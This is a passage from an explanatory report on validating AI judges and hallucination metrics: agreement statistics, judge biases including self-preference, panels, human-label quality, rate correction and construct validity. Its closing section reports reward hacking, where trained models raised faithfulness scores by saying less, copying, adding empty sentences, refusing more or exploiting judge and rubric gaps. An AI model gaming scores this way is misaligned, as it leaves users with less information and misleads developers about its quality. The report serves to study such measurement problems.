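If both graders flagged 10% of the replies at random, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the judge that never flags, expected and observed agreement are both 90%, so kappa is 0.

In one check in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge model's verdicts on whether responses were faithful matched human labels in 102 of 105 cases. But the judge had marked every response as faithful, so it missed all three that people considered inaccurate.

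Kappa also depends on how common hallucinations are. If half of the 100 replies had contained one and the graders had still disagreed on five in each direction, kappa would have been 0.80 instead of 0.44. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judge models with human labels. In MT-Bench, one of its test sets, experts had labelled each pair of answers as first better, second better or a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Kappa's correction for chance agreement explains only part of this gap. The 85% also leaves out the pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. If the three labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.51 would correspond to a raw agreement of about 67%.

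When graders give scores instead of verdicts, testers often report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, and there are $n$ items without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and −1 when one reverses the other. For example, a customer who cares most about the fee might rank three versions of the assistant's reply in this order: the long one with the correct fee, the short one with the wrong fee, and the long one with the wrong fee. Their ROUGE-1 scores were 0.51, 0.96 and 0.50, which swaps the first two, so the correlation is 0.5.

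Scores can be wrong even when their rank correlation is perfect. Suppose five assistants hallucinate in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of their replies, and a judge reports 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 20%. The order is right, but the reported rate for the best assistant is six times its true rate. The airline could use this judge to choose an assistant, but not to estimate how many customers get false information or to decide which replies to block. Similarly, the versions of FActScore ranked ten models almost identically but gave very different totals.

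### Older metrics against human labels

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six kinds of hallucination metric on four datasets and 37 language models. Two of the datasets had human labels, which they used to check the metrics on five subsets:

| Metric | Average | Lowest | Highest | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.84 | Weighted F1 |
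| Ensemble of five metrics | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.96 | PR-AUC |
| Questions generated from the output and checked against the source | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.82 | PR-AUC |
| Classifier trained on dialogue | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.83 | Weighted F1 |
| BERTScore against the source | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.83 | PR-AUC |
| Trained consistency scorer | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.65 | PR-AUC |

The last column matters because the two measures differ. Weighted F1 is for yes-or-no verdicts, and averages the F1 for hallucinated and sound outputs, weighted by how common each is. PR-AUC is for scores without a fixed threshold, and summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives about 0.50 on PR-AUC and 0.50 to 0.56 on weighted F1. The consistency scorer was therefore no better than chance on average and GPT-4 was clearly better, but the gap between 0.74 and 0.50 is not an exact measure of how much better it was.

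Combining metrics did not make them reliable, as the ensemble was excellent on two subsets but worse than chance on a third. Most of the metrics correlated weakly with each other. Two of them overlapped by more than 80% on some of the data, but only because both flagged every answer as a hallucination.

The choice of metric could reverse a conclusion about a model. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer, which lowered their BERTScore but raised their scores from GPT-4 and the dialogue classifier.

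*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines what happens when researchers use a poor metric to test hallucination detectors. Many studies had counted an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE overlap with a reference answer was below 0.3. Three people labelled 200 answers from a small Mistral model, with a kappa of 0.80 between them, and the study compared two automatic graders with their labels:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Kappa with people |
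|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

Both graders caught almost all the hallucinations, but 60% of the answers ROUGE flagged were not hallucinations. The gap between the graders would probably be smaller on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which they disagreed.

They then re-tested the detectors with the judge model's labels, measuring AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On one set of questions, the AUROC of a detector that measures how predictable the answer's words are fell from 0.85 to 0.58. (The study reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%.) Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.84 to 0.73. Measuring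 only the length of the answers worked about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors.

### The same accuracy with opposite errors

Current judges are better than the older GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, but a single accuracy figure may still not show what kinds of errors a judge makes. Godbole and Jia (2025) studied this in *Verify with Caution*, using five graders that check whether a document supports a claim. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a grader accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches.

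On one set of summaries, GPT-4 Turbo and a small trained classifier had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the best system's error rate by 12 percentage points and the classifier overestimated it by 11. When one unsupported claim was enough for a whole summary to count as wrong, these gaps grew to 18 and 21 points.

Comparisons between systems were also unreliable. On the datasets with enough systems to compare, GPT-4 Turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong, either by finding a significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. But when people found one system significantly better, none of the five graders rated the other significantly better.

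Godbole and Jia also found that the graders relied heavily on shared wording and tended to accept unsupported claims that copied most of the document's words and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. Similarity scores have a similar bias.

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, found opposite errors in much newer graders. They compared GPT-6 Sol with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. On 2,675 answers based on supplied documents, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's decision model both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. The last two columns below show the hallucination rate each judge would report, calculated from the judges' error rates.

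| Judge | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged | Reported if the true rate is 35% | Reported if the true rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 52% | 32% |
| Perplexity's decision model | 31.5% | 3.2% | 26% | 6% |

People had found hallucinations in 35% of these answers. If a system's true rate were 5%, GPT-6 Sol's estimate of the hallucination rate would be more than six times too high, because it flags many sound answers and these would far outnumber the hallucinated ones. The airline might still prefer GPT-6 Sol for choosing which replies a person should read, since it misses few hallucinations.

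### How good are current judges?

Judge models agree closely with people when the answer is short and the right answer is known. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026), people agreed with GPT-5 mini's verdicts on 99% of a sample of short factual answers. GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave the same verdict on about 98%.

People agree less with an AI judge when it has to make finer distinctions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) checked a Gemini judge on three tasks. People agreed with the judge on all 200 answers when it only had to tell refusals from hallucinations, but on 83% and 86% of answers in the two harder tasks.

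*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) shows how a judge can rank models correctly despite mistakes on single answers. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators graded the same answers from four models, and disagreed on 7% to 10% of them. These are the shares of answers that each counted as complete:

| Model | People | GPT-5.6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.4% | 41.9% |
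| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.2% | 36.1% |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. The judge scored every model slightly too high, and itself by the largest margin, though the differences are too small to prove much.

Open-ended replies can be much harder to grade. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five LLM judges checked replies from two small models acting as dental-hygiene coaches. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged hallucinations in 39% of one model's replies, while IBM's Granite-4.2-30B flagged at most 7% of the same replies. No expert had labelled the replies, so the study could not show whether GPT-6.1 Sol had found real errors or raised false alarms.

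A judge's small errors on single steps can add up to many wrong final verdicts, as with all-pass rubrics. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) therefore had people check the final labels used to compute its results, rather than each intermediate decision.

Splitting the scoring into steps can still improve agreement with human judgement. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored answers about videos by finding the checkable sentences, splitting them into claims and comparing each claim with the cited part of the video. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.84, compared with 0.59 for the next-best judge method. The human labels covered only 80 answers to 20 questions.

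### When a leaderboard changes its graders

When Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index on 6 August 2026, it replaced three older graders with GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Luna replaced GPT-4o on a test of expert questions, Qwen3 235B on a test with long documents, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience.

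Most models' scores on the index changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. The largest rise was 2.7 points, for Muse Spark 1.2. Part of the change may not be due to the new graders, because the same update also changed the tasks and the grading of τ³-Banking.

The update is reassuring about the overall ranking. But each of these tests has only a small weight in the index, so anyone who relies on a single test should compare its scores before and after such a change.

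### Order, length and tone

Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a bias pushes the score in one direction. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) measured several biases of judges that choose the better of two answers. They changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, counted how many verdicts flipped, and subtracted the number that flipped when they repeated the same prompt.

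Swapping the order of the answers flipped 37% of verdicts for one judge from 2024 and 21% for another, but at most 6% for any of five language models from 2026. Order still biased all eight decision models that the study tested, one of them on 24% of its verdicts.

A judge can be biased by the order of the answers and still give the same verdicts every time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when they repeated a test, although it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. This removes the advantage of position but also discards information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered the accuracy of three judges by 7 to 11 points on a set of deliberately misleading examples.

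Findings on how answer length affects judges' verdicts seem inconsistent. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and rank each other's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.3 places out of eight. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better of two answers with filler, all five judges from 2026 became biased against that answer.

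These results are compatible if judges reward extra content but not extra words. The longer medical answers may have been more complete, which was one of the grading criteria. *Judging the Judges* also found that some judges preferred padded answers, while Claude preferred shorter ones. The pleasantries in the airline assistant's reply might therefore raise its score with one judge and lower it with another.

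Tone had a larger effect. When Lukassen and colleagues used a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful version of the better answer, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also affected the language models from 2026. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote these versions and may also have made the answers less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been justified.

### Do judges favour their own models?

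A judge that usually ranks its own model's answers first may be biased, or the answers may be the best. Ansari and colleagues separate the two by comparing the judge with the other judges on the same answer:

$$\text{self-preference} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Results for four of them:

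| Judge | Places gained by its own answers | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Opus almost always put its own answers first, but so did most of the other judges. The Qwen models appear to show little preference for their own answers in the last column only because those answers were weak.

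The main test hid the models' names from the judges and still found the bias, so hiding names doesn't solve the problem. Showing the names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a smaller set of questions. However, if GPT-5.6 Sol rated its own answers higher for a quality that doctors also value, the formula's comparison with other judges would still count this as bias. The doctors' review was still incomplete.

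*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference between different models from the same family. Judges from four older families of open models gave models in their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges did. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Part of the preference may therefore be for a familiar style.

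The preference doesn't appear in every test. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards models from their own family. Testers should therefore measure the bias on their own task, or use a judge from a family they aren't testing.

### How much does a panel of judges help?

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote would correct most of them. In practice, they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, a panel of $k$ judges is worth

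$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a tester needs human labels to identify the best judge. An earlier study by Verga and colleagues, which Kohli discusses, compared a panel with the average judge rather than the best one, and the panel did better.

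In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt also outperformed its best member, even though the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence also makes results look too certain. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. In 28% of simulated comparisons, a difference between two systems was statistically significant only when the ten votes on each item counted as ten observations.

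A few human labels can improve the judges. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which tests how agents handle private information, showed judges how people had labelled other responses to the same prompt. Every pair of judges then agreed more, and their verdicts moved closer to carefully checked labels.

### What are human labels worth?

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. Suppose people are right on 90% of yes-or-no verdicts. A perfect judge would agree with them 90% of the time. A judge that is also right on 90% of verdicts, with independent errors, would agree with them 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. But if the judge made exactly the same mistakes as the people, agreement would be 100% and the comparison would reveal none of those mistakes.

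Human judges often disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers, but excluded one researcher's judgements for poor quality. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.48.

They may also apply different standards. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators checked mostly different sets of claims. Three judge models agreed with the first annotator on 80% to 90% of the claims and with the second on 90% to 95%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement, and it isn't clear that the annotator was right.

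Some errors are visible only to an expert, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. Careful people can miss others. Two trainers agreed on some SimpleQA questions in which a third later found defects. A tester can ask an expert to review the cases where people and a strong judge disagree, but this won't find the errors that both missed.

### Could a judge replace one of the annotators?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing a judge with individual people instead of with a majority verdict. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It works like this:

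1. Leave out one annotator, say Ben.
2. For each item, check whether Ben or the judge agrees with more of the remaining annotators.
3. Compute the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as Ben, $\rho_J$, and the share on which Ben did at least as well as the judge, $\rho_B$. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho_J$ is significantly greater than $\rho_B - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
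5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and Ben tie on 80 of 100 replies, the judge does better on 8, and Ben does better on 12. Then $\rho_J$ is 0.88 and $\rho_B$ is 0.92. Before the correction in step 5, the judge doesn't win with an allowance of 0.10 ($p \approx 0.09$) but wins with 0.15 ($p \approx 0.01$). The tester should therefore set the allowance before seeing the results.

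On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with one or more of the prompts. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, so current models would probably do better. However, trying many combinations of model and prompt makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so a tester who does this should confirm the winner on new items.

Passing the test doesn't show that the judge is right, because a judge can easily match one annotator when the annotators disagree a lot. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version for datasets in which different people label different items, checks whether adding the judge to a group of annotators would noticeably lower their agreement. The paper recommends reporting how much the annotators agree with each other alongside the test result, and notes that the test can't detect errors that people and the judge share.

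Sometimes more than one verdict is defensible. Suppose the assistant had written "the fee is usually around €40". Some annotators would call this a hallucination, and others would accept it as a hedged estimate. A majority vote gives a 6–4 split the same label as a unanimous verdict, so a judge that agrees with the minority is scored as wrong.

As with an unclear policy rule, the tester can keep the individual labels and report a range. If 10 of 200 replies are clearly hallucinated and another 10 are disputed, the hallucination rate is between 5% and 10%. Dropping the disputed replies would give 5.3% and make the judge look more accurate than it is, because it would remove the hardest cases. If the disagreement is between groups, such as customers and lawyers, the tester can also check the judge against each group separately. *AltRA-Test* has variants for this.

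### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge misses hallucinations and how often it raises false alarms, the reported rate can be corrected. Let $s$ be the share of hallucinations it catches, $f$ the share of sound answers it flags, and $p$ the true hallucination rate. The judge then reports a rate of

$$o = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{o-f}{s-f}$$

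If the judge catches 80% of hallucinations, flags 5% of sound answers and reports a hallucination rate of 10%, the true rate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about 6.7%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 67 are hallucinated, and the judge catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 sound answers, so almost half of its 100 flags are wrong.

The result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester estimated the 5% from 200 sound answers, of which the judge flagged 10. The 95% confidence interval is then roughly 2% to 8%:

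| Sound answers flagged | Corrected hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 8% | 2.8% |

If the judge actually flagged more than 10% of sound answers, the formula would give a negative rate.

The error rates also have to stay the same from one system to another. Godbole and Jia tested this by measuring a classifier's error rates on one system's answers and using them to correct its estimates for five others. The table shows the average error of the estimates in percentage points. For the last column, they instead adjusted the classifier's threshold so that its estimate for the first system matched the human one.

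| Source of the answers | No correction | Formula | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Web search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Business data from Yelp | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The formula made the estimates worse on three of the four sets. It did worst when the first system had the fewest hallucinations, because there were too few to estimate what share of them the classifier catches. Moving the threshold helped every time, but it requires a grader that returns a score rather than just a verdict.

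A judge that makes errors can be relied on to rank systems correctly only if its error rates are the same for every system. Suppose 6.7% of answers from each of two assistants are faulty, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of the first assistant's sound answers and only 2% of the second's, because the second is from the judge's own model family. The judge would report fault rates of 10% for the first assistant and 7.2% for the second.

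### A few human labels and many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids borrowing error rates from another system. The tester runs the judge on a large number of outputs and has people label a small random sample of the same kind. Let $\bar h_n$ be the share that people flag in a sample of $n$ outputs, $\bar j_n$ the share that the judge flags in that sample, and $\bar j_N$ the share that it flags in $N$ other outputs. The estimate is

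$$\hat p = \bar h_n + \lambda\,(\bar j_N - \bar j_n)$$

In the basic version, $\lambda$ is 1. A later version sets $\lambda$ from the data and gives an inaccurate judge less weight.

Suppose the airline has people label 600 random conversations, and they find hallucinations in 40, or 6.7%. The judge flags 60 of the same 600, or 10%. If it also flags 10% of another 10,000 conversations, the estimate stays at 6.7%. If it flags 11%, the labelled sample probably contained fewer hallucinations than usual, and the basic version raises the estimate to 7.7%.

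The benefit is a smaller margin of error, but only if the judge is good enough:

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 600 human labels alone | ±2.0 points |
| Judge that catches 80% and flags 5% of sound answers, $\lambda = 1$ | ±2.0 points |
| The same judge, $\lambda = 0.5$ | ±1.6 points |
| Judge that catches 95% and flags 1% of sound answers, $\lambda = 1$ | ±1.0 point |

With the first judge, the basic version gains nothing, because the number of conversations on which the judge and the people disagree is almost as large as the number that contain hallucinations. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the 600 labels are as informative as about 950 labels would be without the judge. With the second judge, they are as informative as about 2,200.

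Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no such method can save more than half of the human labels when the judge is no more capable than the model it grades. The last row therefore requires a judge that is better at the task than the assistant. Such a judge is hard to find when the assistant runs on one of the best available models, unless the judge has an advantage such as access to the correct fees.

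The method works even if the judge is biased, because the human sample measures the bias. But the human labels must be correct, and the labelled conversations must be a random sample of those the airline wants to describe. The judge also should not have been tuned on the same labels, because it would then look more accurate than it is on other conversations.

If the airline instead labelled 600 complaints, 30% of which contained hallucinations, the first judge would flag 27.5% of the complaints and 10% of ordinary conversations. The basic version would then estimate a hallucination rate of 12.5% (30% + 10% − 27.5%), almost twice the true rate of 6.7%. The airline can include extra complaints if it wants to study them, but it must then weight each conversation to correct for how likely it was to be chosen.

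## Do the scores measure what their names say, and what happens when they become targets?

A score can match human verdicts every time and still measure something other than the property in its name. People and a good judge model would agree that the airline assistant's reply follows three of its four instructions, but that doesn't make 0.75 a measure of how well the assistant served the customer. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property its name refers to. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

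### Four parts of construct validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, break construct validity down into parts that a tester can check. Four of them are especially relevant to scores for AI behaviour:

- Content validity: the test covers every important aspect of the property.
- Convergent validity: the score agrees with other measures of the same property.
- Discriminant validity: the score doesn't simply follow measures of something else, such as general ability.
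- Predictive validity: the score forecasts how the system will behave later.

They then reviewed how well published tests of language models meet such standards. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out the clearly unsuitable ones, which left 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new test or substantially changed an old one.

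| Finding | Share of the 445 tests |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact matching | 81.3% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offers evidence of its construct validity | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions were contested. The last row is also generous, because it includes papers that only argue that their tasks resemble real work. On the 46 papers that two people reviewed, the reviewers' agreement was only moderate (0.52 after correcting for chance). The review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, such as Vectara's leaderboard.

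Bean and colleagues recommend that testers define the property they want to measure, isolate it from other skills, sample tasks representatively, and disclose any reused data. They also recommend guarding against leaked questions, using statistics, analysing errors, and justifying the test's validity. Analysing errors can explain a low score. In its safety report *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI traced one low score for hateful content to requests to translate text, which its policies allow.

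Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergent and discriminant validity. They ran 53 models on 56 tests, dropped eight tests with saturated or unreliable results, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Tests of the same safety property, such as bias, often ranked the models differently, while knowledge tests and reasoning tests, which are supposed to measure different abilities, ranked them much alike.

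When Desai and colleagues separated tests graded by judge models from all others, a shared grading method strongly predicted that two tests would produce similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), but being supposed to measure the same property did not (−0.06). Two judge-graded scores may therefore agree because judge models produced both.

In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with the reasoning tests than the other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

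When tests agree only weakly, one can't substitute for the others. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that tests of the same skill can even rank models in opposite orders. Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad, though, because a property like bias may have several parts that vary separately.

### How valid is a hallucination rate?

Hallucination was not among the eleven properties that Desai and colleagues examined, so the evidence for hallucination rates has to come from other studies.

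No single rate covers every kind of hallucination. AA-Omniscience's rate covers only answers from memory, and Vectara's covers only summaries, so neither counts invented tools or false claims about completed actions.

Different measures of hallucination seem to agree poorly. The two DeepSeek models had very different hallucination rates on summaries than on knowledge questions, and most of the metrics that Kulkarni and colleagues compared correlated only weakly with each other. A fuller check would be to rank the same few dozen models by several published hallucination rates and correlate the rankings.

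Hallucination rates have poor discriminant validity because of how testers define them. AA-Omniscience's rate falls when a model abstains more, and Vectara's falls when summaries get shorter, so both partly measure how much a model says.

Predictive validity is the least tested kind of validity. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) argues that rankings of agents by total score don't hold in new settings. It proposes judging a test by how well its ranking correlates with the ranking on unseen tasks. Nobody appears to have published such a correlation for a hallucination rate.

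The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI. Search Engine Journal reports that GPT-5.5 Instant scored higher than its predecessor on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of replies to health questions. In deployment, the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% over two months. Both improved, but a single comparison can't show how reliably the test score predicts deployed behaviour. HealthBench also measures much more than hallucination, and OpenAI did both measurements itself.

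### Five factuality methods, tested again

A score may stop predicting behaviour once developers train a model to raise it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues re-ran five training methods meant to make models more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original studies had used different models, training data, graders and metrics, so their results were not comparable.

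None of the five fully reproduced in its original setting. FLAME did make biographies more accurate, but its developers had also reported no loss of helpfulness, and that result did not reproduce. FLAME's answers won 37.7% of comparisons against answers from ordinary training, compared with the published 51.2%.

Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the results on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), biographies, and Alpaca-Fact (fact-seeking requests). They used VeriScore to check the claims in the long answers. The wrong-answer column below is calculated from the other published figures.

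| Model | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | TruthfulQA right | Biography claims supported | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
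| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

"Untrained" means not trained with any of the five methods. FAITH has the highest share of supported claims because its biographies are about a sentence long. It was trained on short reference answers and still gives short answers when asked for long ones.

FactGRPO had the only other significant gain. Its F1@K on biographies, measured after a language model had removed irrelevant claims, was 0.342, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. But FactGRPO abstained half as often on SimpleQA, and its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53% of the questions.

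The study doesn't prove that the methods fail at full scale, because it used one small model, trained each method once, and had a smaller training budget than the original studies. Its attempt to reproduce FactGRPO's published results, for example, used a tenth of the original training.

It also found that the choice of metric often changed results more than the choice of training method did. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia page instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking. Setting $K$ from a different group of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

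Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct but only 65% of its rejections were, so its precision figures are probably too low.

### How a score rises without better behaviour

Suppose a developer wants to raise the airline assistant's faithfulness score. Small changes to the reply are enough:

| Change to the reply | Faithfulness | What the customer learns about the fee |
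|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 = 0.80 | A wrong amount |
| Leave out the fee | 4/4 = 1.00 | Nothing |
| Say that "a fee may apply" | 1.00, if the judge accepts it or ignores it | Almost nothing |
| Decline to give any details | No claims to score | Nothing |

None of these changes makes the assistant look up the fee or ask before it changes the booking. Researchers have measured similar effects in trained models.

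**Fewer claims.** Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Their reward for long answers required every claim to be supported. These are the results for Qwen3-4B before and after training, with the last column calculated from the other two:

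| Test | Claims correct | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 28.7% → 75.7% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 89.9% → 97.3% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Answers from a document | 83.6% → 93.1% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |

The share of correct claims rose on all three tests, but only the biographies contained more correct information than before. The answers on the other two tests had fewer errors but also contained less information.

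On SimpleQA, the same model's wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0% of the questions because it learned to decline about 85% of them instead of 27%. Its right answers also fell, from 2.7% to 1.8%. On TriviaQA, right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, so the training also improved accuracy there, although part of the gain may come from practice on questions in the same style. In a similar model, wrong answers fell early in training and accuracy rose mostly later, which suggests that declining is easier to learn than answering correctly.

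**Copied and empty sentences.** Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the supplied documents support. They then tried two common safeguards, a penalty for drifting too far from the original model and a penalty for copying. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" when the question is about a song.

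| Training | Faithfulness | Words | Text copied | Sentences empty | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness only | 98.9% | 14 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 60 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 37 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Faithfulness rose in every case, while agreement with the reference answers fell. Each penalty stopped the increase in copying but led to more empty sentences and refusals. Similarly, Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and biographies with more of these claims received higher rewards.

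A model can learn to write text that exploits a judge's mistakes as well as its known biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this by having a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. It tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge marks as unmet.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges with a rubric preferred a rubric-trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that judges without a rubric preferred the original model in medical consultations, where the trained model wrote four times as much. They preferred the trained model for dialogue and writing, so rubric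 training doesn't always make answers worse.

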